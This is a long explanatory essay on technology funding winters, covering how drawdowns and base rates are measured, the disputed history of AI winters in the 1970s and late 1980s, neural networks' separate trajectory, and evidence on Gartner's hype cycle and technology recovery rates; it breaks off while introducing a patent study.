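# Do a technology's past winters predict its future? Funding downturns and recoveries in AI and other fields

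## What counts as a technology winter?

A technology winter is a deep fall in a field's funding and research activity that lasts for years. Artificial intelligence researchers adapted the phrase from "nuclear winter" in the 1980s to describe what would happen to them if their funding disappeared, and people have since applied it to cryptocurrency and other fields. During a winter, grants become scarce, companies close or change their line of business, and students choose other subjects. Some fields later come back larger than before, while others never do.

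When funding for a field falls, the field may never regain its old size, it may resume much the same work after a pause, or it may grow larger than before, perhaps with different methods. These outcomes look alike in the first year or two, so forecasters use history to estimate how often earlier falls became winters and how often the fields recovered. Their answers depend heavily on how they define a winter and which data they use.

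The signs of a technology winter can be mixed, as they were in early November 2026. Shares in the American technology giants dropped after a week of quarterly results, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, although Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had all signalled that they would keep spending on data centres and chips. Days later, after Americans had voted against data centres, the companies that make chips and networking gear for them lost much more. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, attributed this to investors who expected the building boom to end early. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction (a fall of a tenth or more from a recent high), according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

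### The vocabulary, and a worked example

That episode was a crash, meaning a sharp fall in the prices of shares or other assets tied to a technology. A downturn is broader and covers any marked fall in funding, activity or attention, whether or not it becomes a winter. A drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to the following low. Recovery means a return to the earlier peak on the same measure, with money adjusted for inflation.

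In forecasting, a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a group of past cases, and the group is called the reference class. If six of ten past winters ended in recovery, the base rate of recovery is 60% and the ten winters are the reference class.

An invented field shows how the measurements work. Prices rise by 3% a year, and funding is in millions of dollars.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
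|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding, money of the day | 70 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 44 | 55 | 80 | 104 | 130 |
| Funding, in year 2 prices | 72 | 100 | 73 | 47 | 40 | 49 | 69 | 87 | 106 |

Adjusted for inflation, funding peaks at 100 in year 2 and falls to a low of 40 in year 5. The drawdown is (100 − 40) / 100, or 60%. The decline takes three years, and funding stays below its peak for six years before it recovers in year 9. Without the adjustment, the drawdown is 56% and funding seems to recover a year earlier.

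The largest one-year fall in the table, from year 3 to year 4, is a little over a third. A forecaster who defines a winter as a 50% fall within one year would therefore find none here, while one who measures from peak to low would find a deep one. A field that has lost 60% of its funding must grow by 150% to return to its earlier level. In year 4, nobody yet knows that funding will reach its low in year 5.

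### Different measures, different dates

A field's funding comes from several sources. Governments give grants, venture capitalists buy stakes in young firms, and established companies spend on their own laboratories and equipment. Share prices, publications, patents and press attention can rise or fall at different times.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives yearly totals for corporate investment in AI worldwide. Investment peaked at $360.7 billion in 2021, then fell to $253.3 billion in 2022 and $201.0 billion in 2023, 44% below the peak. It rose to $253.0 billion in 2024 and more than doubled to $581.7 billion in 2025, far above the 2021 peak.

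The total combines several kinds of deal, which fell by very different amounts. Private investment in AI companies, chiefly venture capital and similar funding, fell 28% between 2021 and 2023, from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion. Mergers and acquisitions fell 53%. When one company buys another, most of the money goes to the previous owners, so a good part of the downturn was a drop in spending on buying AI companies. The money available for AI work shrank by less than the total did.

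Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counts 122,511 AI patents in 2023, up 29.6%, although corporate investment fell by about a fifth that year. In 2024 investment grew by 26%, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows patent growth slowing to 8.2%. This is probably partly because patent offices grant patents well after inventors do the work. AI publications, which have shorter delays, more than doubled from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. Someone who looked only at patent counts would see no downturn in 2023 and might see one in 2024, when investment was already recovering.

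Public money is now a small share of AI funding in the United States. According to Stanford HAI, the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone. Cancelling every federal AI grant would therefore hardly change total funding. This makes comparison with the 1970s difficult, because public agencies then paid for much of the field and a cut in grants could amount to a winter by itself.

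Press attention is an even looser measure of a winter. In October 2025, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* noted a surge over a few weeks in stories about AI bubbles and even an AI winter. It attributed the mood partly to an MIT study which claimed that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI spending. Yet corporate investment rose by 130% that year.

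Public interest in self-driving cars faded after companies missed their promises, but funding did not fall with it. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023) reports that self-driving companies received more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average of the previous decade, and that patents rose steadily. Grunewald admitted that he could not find great data, and the 2021 figure is weak evidence about later years. On his numbers, whether self-driving cars went through a winter depends on whether it is measured by press coverage or by investment.

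Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the Stanford investment series, excludes companies' internal research and capital spending, public funding, and all publicly traded companies. It therefore omits the data centre budgets that worried shareholders in November 2026. Total spending on AI could have risen from 2021 to 2023 even though this series fell by 44%.

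According to the same page, one large deal can cause a spike. The takeovers of Nuance, Varian and Proofpoint accounted for $49.4 billion of the roughly $72 billion in mergers and acquisitions that Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) recorded for 2021. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) then listed the Nuance purchase, at the same $19.8 billion, as the largest deal of 2022. Assigning a deal of that size to a different year changes the measured depth of a drawdown.

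### Where to draw the line

Forecasters who want a question with a clear answer usually pick a threshold. William Eden had predicted a new AI winter, and in reply Grunewald, who works on AI governance, defined one as a drawdown of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. He gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2030. Under his definition, loss of interest alone would not count.

In a footnote he listed some earlier falls for comparison.

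| Field | Years | What fell | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2014–2015 | Corporate investment | 49% |
| Cryptocurrency companies | 2018–2019 | Venture and other private investment | 48% |
| Solar energy | 2011–2013 | Investment | 24% |
| British railways | 1845–1850 | Share prices | about 60% |

Only the railways pass 50%, and their figure measures a crash in share prices rather than a fall in investment. AI in 2015 misses the line by one percentage point. If a few more deals had slipped into the following year, Grunewald's rule would have counted 2015 as an AI winter, though hardly anyone in the field calls it one.

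The AI figure depends on the edition of the Stanford index. It matches the 2022 edition, in which corporate investment fell 49%, from $29.2 billion in 2014 to $15.0 billion in 2015. In the 2023 edition, investment rose by about a third over the same two years, from $19.0 billion to $25.4 billion. Stanford HAI explained in that edition that its data supplier keeps adding companies, which makes some past totals larger. That can account for the higher 2015 figure but not the lower 2014 one, so something else in the method or the data must have changed too. The total for 2021 has also doubled, from $176.5 billion in the 2022 edition to $360.7 billion in the 2026 edition. A forecast that relies on a threshold should therefore name the edition of the data as well as the percentage.

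AI funding also fell from 2021 to 2023, a decline that was already under way when Grunewald published in March 2023. The 44% fall does not meet his definition of a winter. But US consumer prices rose by about 12% over those two years. Adjusted for inflation, the fall was almost exactly 50%, so whether it counts as a winter under his definition depends on rounding.

The size of the fall also depends on the price index. Our World in Data adjusts the series for US consumer prices because no index exists for the things AI companies buy. The adjusted figures therefore reflect what else the money could have bought. Some crucial AI technology has rapidly become cheaper, so measured by the computing power it could buy, investment fell by less than 44%, and perhaps not at all.

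Put the three investment falls in Grunewald's list together with the one that ended in 2023, all before inflation, and the count swings with the threshold. A line at 50% gives no winters, 45% gives two, 40% gives three and 20% gives all four. (None of these counts is a base rate, since Grunewald picked his cases because they had fallen.)

Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a more basic objection, that a 50% fall is not always a winter. One of them, titotal, guessed that the dot-com bust would count as a winter under the 50% test, although internet use kept growing afterwards and nobody speaks of an internet winter. Another, Nick Laing, pointed out that a global recession could sharply cut AI spending while development continued at nearly the same rate. Grunewald largely agreed. He replied that some falls of 50% would not really be winters, but that he had deliberately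 chosen a loose test to show that a winter looked unlikely even on terms generous to Eden.

The objection is right that the threshold misses why investors pulled back. Investment can halve because interest rates rose or because investors had overpaid, even if they haven't lost faith in the technology. A better test would also require the fall to last for years and research activity to fall along with investment. By that test, AI from 2021 to 2023 was a downturn rather than a winter, because patents kept climbing and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. But research data arrive late, so a forecaster using this test may have to wait years to learn whether a winter has begun.

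### Onset and recovery are separate forecasts

Estimating how likely a healthy field is to enter a winter takes different evidence from estimating how likely a field is to recover after losing most of its funding. The first rate is calculated over all healthy fields, and the second only over fields that have already lost most of their funding.

Suppose a researcher follows 40 fields for 25 years each, a total of 1,000 field-years, and finds that 20 had a winter and 15 of those later recovered. The hazard rate, or the chance that a winter begins in a given year if one has not begun already, is roughly 2%, and the base rate of recovery is 75%. If the researcher then adds another 40 fields that had no winters in the same 25 years, the hazard rate halves to about 1%. The recovery rate stays at 75% because the new fields had nothing to recover from.

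Even a thorough book about those 20 winters could help readers estimate only how likely a field is to recover from a winter, not how likely a winter is to begin, because it would leave out the years in which nothing went wrong. Most writing about technology winters also leaves out such years.

The two estimates can be combined only if both use the same definition of a winter. At 2% a year, the chance that a winter begins within ten years is about 18%. If a quarter of winters never end in recovery, the chance that a permanent winter begins in that decade is between 4% and 5%. Someone who is pessimistic about avoiding a winter can therefore still be optimistic about the field's long-term future.

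The drawdown threshold used to define a winter affects both the number of winters and the recovery rate. In a hypothetical set of ten downturns, six have drawdowns of 25% and all six fields recover, while four have drawdowns of 70% and only one of those fields recovers. If the threshold is 20%, all ten downturns count as winters and the recovery rate is 70%. Raising it to 50% leaves four winters and a recovery rate of 25%.

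## How many winters has AI had, and how deep were they?

Most histories of artificial intelligence count two winters, one from 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 to 1993. In this account, researchers in the 1960s promised thinking machines within a generation, governments lost patience and cut their grants, and a new boom around 1980 ended much the same way. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) and *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) both give broadly this account, though the first dates the earliest cuts to the late 1960s and both extend the second winter into the mid-1990s. Neither gives yearly funding, so the depth of the winters must be pieced together from the budgets of single programmes, membership rolls and company accounts.

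The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the first winter never happened. He accepts the second but thinks it lasted about two decades.

### The disputed winter of the 1970s

The case for a winter in the 1970s rests on three government decisions. In 1966 the ALPAC committee, a panel of scientists working for the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported so unfavourably on machine translation that American funding for it dried up. In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of practical work on industrial automation and of research into how the brain works, but opposed funding the more ambitious attempts to join the two in a science of machine intelligence. In the United States, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment,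 which barred the military from supporting basic research with no direct use in its own operations. This mattered a great deal to AI because the Pentagon agency ARPA (later DARPA) reportedly spent more on the field than the rest of the world combined.

Haigh doubts that these add up to a general collapse. He writes that the British council commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. It is unclear whether or how an attack on one controversial laboratory led to cuts abroad.

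The dates also fit poorly with a winter beginning in 1974. ALPAC reported eight years earlier and dealt only with translation. Haigh dates the American law to 1973, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives 1969. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* gives the law's number as Public Law 91-121, which fits the earlier date because the 91st Congress sat in 1969 and 1970. If 1969 is right, ARPA started a large new speech-recognition programme, at $3 million a year, two years after the law that supposedly froze its AI spending.

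Haigh's main evidence is that the field kept growing. SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its deepest, it had 3,500. Membership had grown by more than 20% a year since 1973, slightly faster than before. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, according to Google's Ngram counts.

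These figures rule out a winter in which students and researchers desert a field, but they are much weaker evidence about funding. Joining a society costs little. If funding had stayed level from 1973 to mid-1978, the amount per SIGART member would have fallen by almost two-thirds, and the membership figures would be the same. Computer science was also growing quickly. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). That is growth of about 20% a year, close to SIGART's rate, so AI may only have kept pace with computer science as a whole.

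Word counts are even weaker evidence. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in attacks on the field as often as in praise of it, and Haigh himself says its use stopped growing in the mid-1960s, when ARPA's laboratories were well funded.

AI funding is easiest to trace at the few places that received most of it. The National Research Council found that ARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", although officials began to ask for more interim reports and more tangible results. According to the Good Science Project, under George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s, ARPA also took a narrower view of what was useful to the armed services.

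Some projects did lose their funding. ARPA ended its speech programme after five years and, following a dispute over whether the systems had met their targets, did not fund the five-year follow-up it had planned. The programme had cost about four times as much per year as the AI work in Project MAC, MIT's big ARPA-funded computing project of the 1960s. ARPA did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984. It also stopped funding a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute.

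Inflation also reduced the value of research funding. American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 1974 and 1980, so a laboratory that received the same number of dollars each year lost about 40% of its purchasing power over that period. A laboratory might have had to shrink even if its grant barely fell in dollars, though cheaper computers offset some of the loss.

Haigh has since conceded that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon went through a funding "frost" in the 1970s, according to a January 2026 TWiT report on a podcast interview with him. He argues that their bad years came to be seen as the whole field's because people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. This seems right for research activity, which plainly grew, so a field-wide winter is hard to find in the 1970s. The case for winters in machine translation, in speech recognition and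 perhaps in Britain is much stronger. But neither Haigh nor the two-winter histories give a figure for total funding, which could still change this conclusion.

### The expert-systems bust

Both Haigh and the conventional histories describe a collapse in the late 1980s. The boom before it centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist such as a doctor or a geologist, wrote down the rules the specialist seemed to follow, ran them on test cases, and went back to ask about the mistakes. The best-known commercial example, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into manufacturing instructions. It began with 480 rules, and the company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

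By 1985 investment had reached about $1 billion a year, according to the estimates Senator gives. Governments also put money in. Japan started its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could process knowledge and converse in ordinary language, and Toosi and colleagues put the country's ten-year plan at more than $1.3 billion. Fear of Japan led Washington to spend more too. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military uses of AI such as self-driving vehicles. A trade-press article that Newman (1984) reposted in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84* shows its budget rising from $50 million to $95 million in fiscal 1985.

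Expert systems proved expensive to maintain. Haigh reports that by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its own, and few other companies could afford that. The programs could not learn, and they became unreliable at the edges of what their rules covered. They also tended to handle only a small part of a professional's work. In Senator's example, diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's job, so automating it saved little. Many software firms sold empty "shells" for customers to fill with rules, although collecting the rules was the costly part.

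Lisp machines, workstations with processors designed to run the main programming language of AI research, failed for a more ordinary commercial reason. Companies such as Sun sold general-purpose workstations to a far larger market at far lower prices, and these soon overtook Lisp machines. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987, and Symbolics, the best-known manufacturer, was laying off staff by May 1988.

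Strategic Computing's speech research went well, but at the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the program's showpiece, a self-driving land vehicle, and the agency's leaders turned to high-performance computing. Budget cuts under President Reagan added to the retreat. The Fifth Generation project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s. Elsewhere, statistical methods that learned from large bodies of text had displaced hand-written rules for parsing sentences by about 1992, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Much of this matched a worst case that the Yale professor Drew McDermott had sketched in 1984.

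### Measuring the fall

The surviving figures for this winter conflict on how bad it was. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an unsigned online history, reports that DARPA's spending on expert systems rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988, then fell to $3 million in 1989–1990. That 42% drop is less than the 50% that Grunewald's definition of a winter requires.

Funding for Strategic Computing as a whole seems to have held up better. According to the bookseller ThriftBooks's description of Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research from 1983 to 1993. That averages $100 million a year, slightly more than the budget planned for 1985. DARPA can't have cut the total very far for long, so most of the money AI lost must have gone to other kinds of computing.

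The best survey of the period is the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, from about 1994. American spending on AI research had stayed just above $200 million a year since 1990, which meant a fall of roughly a tenth after inflation. The federal government paid three-quarters of the total. The data start too late to show whether there was a larger cut earlier. The department warned that shrinking defence budgets were already pushing money away from basic research.

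The same survey found that AI vendors' revenues more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, even though the field was in a winter. By 1993, more AI software was on sale than ever. But four publicly traded vendors lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million over those six years, and dozens of firms entered and left the market, so investors had good reason to stay away.

Four of the most prominent expert-systems firms, Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp, no longer exist. According to Senator's dates, all four were still in business in 1993, when the winter is supposed to have ended. The first to disappear was Carnegie Group, which a British company bought in 1998.

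Estimates leave it unclear whether the market for expert systems shrank or grew after 1993. The Commerce Department valued the North American market at $350 million in 1993, including $171 million of systems that corporations built for themselves and $150 million of vendors' sales and licences. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of roughly $250 million. That is 29% below the full 1993 figure, but two-thirds above the 1993 figure for vendors' sales and licences, if those are all the later estimate covers.

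### Six years or two decades

Much of the disagreement over length comes from where each account ends the winter. The usual end date, 1993, is about when expert systems reached their low, according to *AI winter*, so the six years run from peak to low. Haigh counts until recovery. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and returned to its 1986 level only in the early 2010s, some 25 years after the peak. (Scheduling affects any single year's total. Senator notes that the American meeting, AAAI, skipped 1985 because the field's other main meeting, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, came to North America.) By 2010, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still declining.

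But the stopping point does not explain everything, because the decline in attendance still lasts 13 years rather than six when measured only from peak to low. The timing was different again for practical use. At a conference for AI systems already in use at companies and agencies, Senator counted the word "expert" in six of 30 paper titles in 1989, eight of 21 in 1991 and one of 17 in 1995. So expert systems were still gaining ground among working applications four years after the winter's usual starting date.

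Haigh's long measures also exaggerate the drop in AI work because they depend on the label "artificial intelligence", which people had reasons to avoid. Companies that kept using rule-based programs relabelled them "business logic", and researchers chose words such as "informatics" or "analytics" for their work. By the time attendance recovered, the community had spread from two dominant general meetings to about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots and computer vision.

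Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, show how well established the longer winter is in popular histories. They took sixteen published charts of AI's history, rescaled each to run from +10 at its warmest to −10 at its coldest, and found that the charts typically show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. The method cannot show how deep that winter was, since every chart's lowest point scores −10 whatever it represents. The charts are also not independent, because Toosi and colleagues adapted theirs from another on the list. The charts leave out the Semantic Web, an attempt to label web pages so that programs could reason about their contents, which set off a research boom between 2000 and 2010. The ACM classifies it under information systems, not AI.

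Publication counts don't fit well with a long winter. Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018), in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, found that the yearly number of AI papers grew eightfold between 1996 and 2017, while the number of computer science papers as a whole grew sixfold. Comparing only the first and last years could hide a slump in between, and some of the growth came from the boom after 2012. Still, AI would have had trouble outgrowing computer science if AI research had declined for most of that period.

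Haigh also cites the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which no AI researcher won from 1995 to 2010. The award is a poor gauge because no AI researcher won it between 1975 and 1994 either, and those years include the entire expert-systems boom.

South Korea is the clearest exception to a worldwide winter. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the "Spring" of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, counted Korean books and articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence" and found steady growth through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Researchers who had returned from American universities in 1985 founded the country's first AI association. They worked on getting computers to read handwritten Hangul, the Korean alphabet, and government and industry funded work in the field. In 1994 Korean researchers hosted an international conference on neural computing, with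 300 papers by speakers from twenty countries.

Haigh cites Shin as showing that publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily. Publications did, but for funding Shin documents only that new money arrived and gives no yearly amounts. Two of the three keywords will also have picked up ordinary brain research. South Korea was starting from almost nothing, having begun to make computers only in the early 1980s, and a beginner can grow quickly while established countries cut back. AI there has not always flourished since then, according to *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*. The case shows that the winter was not global, but it does little to show that the American one was mild.

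### Neural networks on a separate calendar

Neural networks, the method behind today's leading AI systems, rose and fell on quite different dates. A neural network learns by adjusting numerical weights on the connections between simple units, so people don't have to write its rules by hand. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the Mark I Perceptron, with military funding. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs.

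In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a neural network with a single layer of weights cannot compute some very simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Extra layers remove the limitation, but researchers then lacked a good way to train them, and most computer scientists dropped the subject. Patrick Winston's AI textbook, the most widely adopted of the 1970s, never mentioned neural networks, and Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in her 1983 textbook. Some work continued in engineering schools under the name of pattern recognition. Neural networks were therefore out of favour throughout the expert-systems boom, when money for AI was plentiful.

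Neural network research revived shortly before expert systems failed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train networks with several layers by backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. Publications on neural networks grew tenfold between 1980 and 1990, according to figures from Guice cited in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016).

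Funding for neural networks then boomed, even though this was the second year of the second AI winter. In November 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that DARPA would spend $33 million on neural networks over 17 months, or about $23 million a year. That was more than four times what the agency was spending on expert systems at their peak. DARPA had also proposed an eight-year programme worth $390 million, according to *Military Funding*, a page on Swarthmore College's website. The page quotes one of the agency's office directors as announcing that "the future of machine intelligence is not AI".

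Bell Labs' digit-reading neural networks went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, but Haigh describes neural networks as marginal from the mid-1990s until the 2010s. Their supporters called their work machine learning or, later, deep learning, partly because the AI label had become embarrassing and partly because researchers who built rule-based systems still dominated the main AI societies. When the chair of Europe's main AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

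These lean years look more like a plateau than a winter, since no source gives a figure for a decline. Shoham and colleagues found that the number of papers on neural networks grew by 3% a year from 2010 to 2014, then by 37% a year from 2014 to 2017, reaching about two and a half times its 2014 level. The turning point was 2012, when AlexNet, a network that Hinton built with two students and trained on cheap graphics chips, beat every rival by a wide margin in a leading image-recognition contest. Growth in publications sped up about two years later.

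### One winter, two or five

AI has had one winter if a winter must reach most of the field. It began in the late 1980s, and even for that one the funding record is patchy. Including the 1970s cuts at leading laboratories gives the usual count of two. The count rises to four if machine translation and neural networks are treated as separate fields, and to five if the neural networks' lean years are also accepted as a winter. The table lists these five candidates, with separate rows where different measures of the same period disagree.

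| Candidate | Measure | Depth | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, from 1966 | US government funding | Funding dried up; no figures | About 20 years | IBM's statistical methods, late 1980s |
| Leading laboratories, 1974–1980 | Government grants | Small in dollars at three US laboratories, larger after inflation; all of the speech programme | Six years; about eight for speech | Expert systems and fear of Japan |
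| The same years, whole field | SIGART membership | No fall; it nearly tripled | None | Nothing to end |
| AI as a whole, from the late 1980s | DARPA spending on expert systems | 42% | Two years or less to the low; recovery unknown | Unclear; money moved to other methods |
| The same winter | Conference attendance | Sharp; no figure | 13 years to the low, about 25 to recovery | Growth of specialised conferences |
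| The same winter | Use of "artificial intelligence" in books | More than two-thirds | Over 20 years | Deep learning |
| Neural networks, from 1969 | Place in computer science teaching and research | Almost complete | About 17 years | Backpropagation |
| Neural networks, from the mid-1990s | Research papers | No known fall; 3% growth a year in 2010–2014 | About 15 years | Graphics chips, more data and AlexNet |

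## How often does a technology recover after interest in it falls?

AI has had between one and five winters, depending on who is counting. That is too few for a useful base rate, so forecasters also use cases from other technologies. In 2024 The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* estimated that about four in ten technologies that fall out of favour later rise again. Schmoch (2007), in *Double-boom cycles and the comeback of science-push and market-pull*, studied patents and found that half of 44 complex technologies boomed, slumped and boomed again. The two results are similar but measure different things, and missing or unfinished cases could change either one substantially.

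### Gartner's hype cycle

The Economist used charts from Gartner, which sells research and advice to buyers of information technology. Gartner introduced its hype cycle in 1995. In 1992, Howard Fosdick had observed in a small trade magazine that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is much use to a company's computing department. David Gerard, a cryptocurrency critic who objects to how Bitcoin's supporters use the chart, reports that the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph and his phrase "hype phase". Fosdick wanted to help readers tell which technologies had a future, and he did not assume that all of them did.

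Gartner draws the hype cycle as a single curve, with time or maturity along the bottom and expectations or visibility up the side. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes what usually happens in each of the cycle's five phases.

| Phase | What usually happens |
|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity, though only prototypes exist |
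| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups crowd in, and the flaws of the first products begin to show |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear and companies learn what they are good for; adoption often starts well below 5% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins, at about 30% of the intended users |

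They estimate that a normal technology takes five to eight years to move through the curve. Fast ones take two to four years and may skip the peak and trough, as text messaging did. Slow ones, such as email, take a decade or two.

A technology can be in the trough without being in a winter, because the trough is a low point in reputation and money may still be coming in. Linden and Fenn thought later-stage investors might be keen to buy then because suppliers' shares are cheap.

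Reaching the plateau also differs from recovering to an earlier peak. According to Linden and Fenn, media excitement drives the curve's first rise, while better products and growing adoption drive the later one. A technology may therefore reach the plateau while newspapers write far less about it than they once did. Linden and Fenn expected the hype to disappear once a technology was fully mature.

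Analysts place each technology on the chart by judgement, without a formula. Linden and Fenn call this a "consensus assessment of hype and maturity", with more weight on hype early on and on maturity later. Dozens of analysts may argue over one chart, using sales forecasts, conversations with suppliers and customers, and Google search trends.

A technology can occupy two positions on the hype cycle at once. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope of enlightenment for call centres but in the trough for desktop computers. Analysts dislike moving an entry backwards, because it amounts to admitting a mistake, but they sometimes do it. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, were on the slope in 2023 and at the bottom of the trough a year later. Gartner's analysts blamed problems with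 capacity, reliability and cost after a rush of new generative AI services, and added that these might be growing pains. A count of recoveries made in 2023 would therefore have included one that had reversed by 2024. The AI chart that Gartner (2026) described in October again contains repositioned technologies.

A more basic problem is that the chart has only one curve. Analysts can't show a technology that climbs steadily or one that dies, so every technology placed to the right of the peak seems to have passed through it. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

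Linden and Fenn believed that most technologies follow the curve because people react to novelty in much the same way each time, but they also described exceptions. "Phoenix" technologies, among them AI, swing repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghosts", such as interactive television, work but attract too few users. Some technologies become obsolete before they reach the plateau, as analogue high-definition television did when the digital version arrived, and others become part of larger products. Linden and Fenn didn't count the technologies in any of these groups, so readers of their guide can't work out how often a technology recovers from the trough.

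### What happened when people checked

An early study, *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010), tested whether Gartner's positions were reliable. It examined 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. It compared the positions of three of them with counts of news articles and search requests. The three were tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. Steinert and Leifer strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the company to adopt a mathematical model linking positions to data. Seven years is about how long a technology normally takes to move along the whole curve, so the study was a better test of Gartner's method than of how often technologies recover.

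In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed research on the model and looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data. They found inconsistencies in the company's reports. The general pattern could still hold even if Gartner places individual technologies unreliably on its chart, and testing that requires following many technologies for a long time.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, looked for a retrospective of Gartner's hype cycle charts, found nothing useful and wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which appears in Machine Learning Times. The technologies on the 1995 chart had fared differently. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had become so common that people no longer noticed it, while "emergent computing" had dropped out of sight. Speech recognition had seemed almost ready in 1995 but took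 decades more.

Mullany reviewed every annual chart Gartner published for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). He thought people believe in the cycle because they unconsciously improve their memories of old predictions, and because they are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and forget the ones that failed (survivorship bias). According to the summary of his analysis in Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle*, the charts also left out most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 when those technologies were in their early stages.

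Mullany's conclusion about the median technology means that fewer than half complete the cycle, but it doesn't give the odds of recovery for a technology that has already fallen. The Economist extended his work with Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use, and that of those that enter the trough, "six in ten do not rise again".

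The article gives examples of technologies that did not follow the pattern. Cloud computing and social media spread without a general bust, although individual companies such as Myspace failed. Home 3D printers, carbon nanotubes and Web3 (a proposed version of the web built on blockchains) went from euphoria to disappointment and had not recovered by 2024.

The Economist did not publish how many technologies it followed or how it decided when one had entered the trough or risen out of it. If 50 technologies entered the trough, the 95% confidence interval for the four-in-ten recovery rate, allowing for chance alone, would be about 26% to 54%. With 200, it would be about 33% to 47%.

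The missing rules may matter even more, because a different choice of measure could move many technologies into or out of the group that "fell". Grunewald counted solar power as a downturn because investment in it fell, but The Economist describes it as growing smoothly, much like cloud computing.

### Patents that boom twice

Schmoch, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany, compared several decades of patent applications, scientific publications and market figures such as sales, rather than relying on analysts' opinions. He and a colleague, Grupp, had noticed in 1992 that patents in lasers and in polyamides, the family of plastics that includes nylon, seemed to move in cycles. Grupp proposed a general model the following year, and Schmoch tested how many technologies fitted it.

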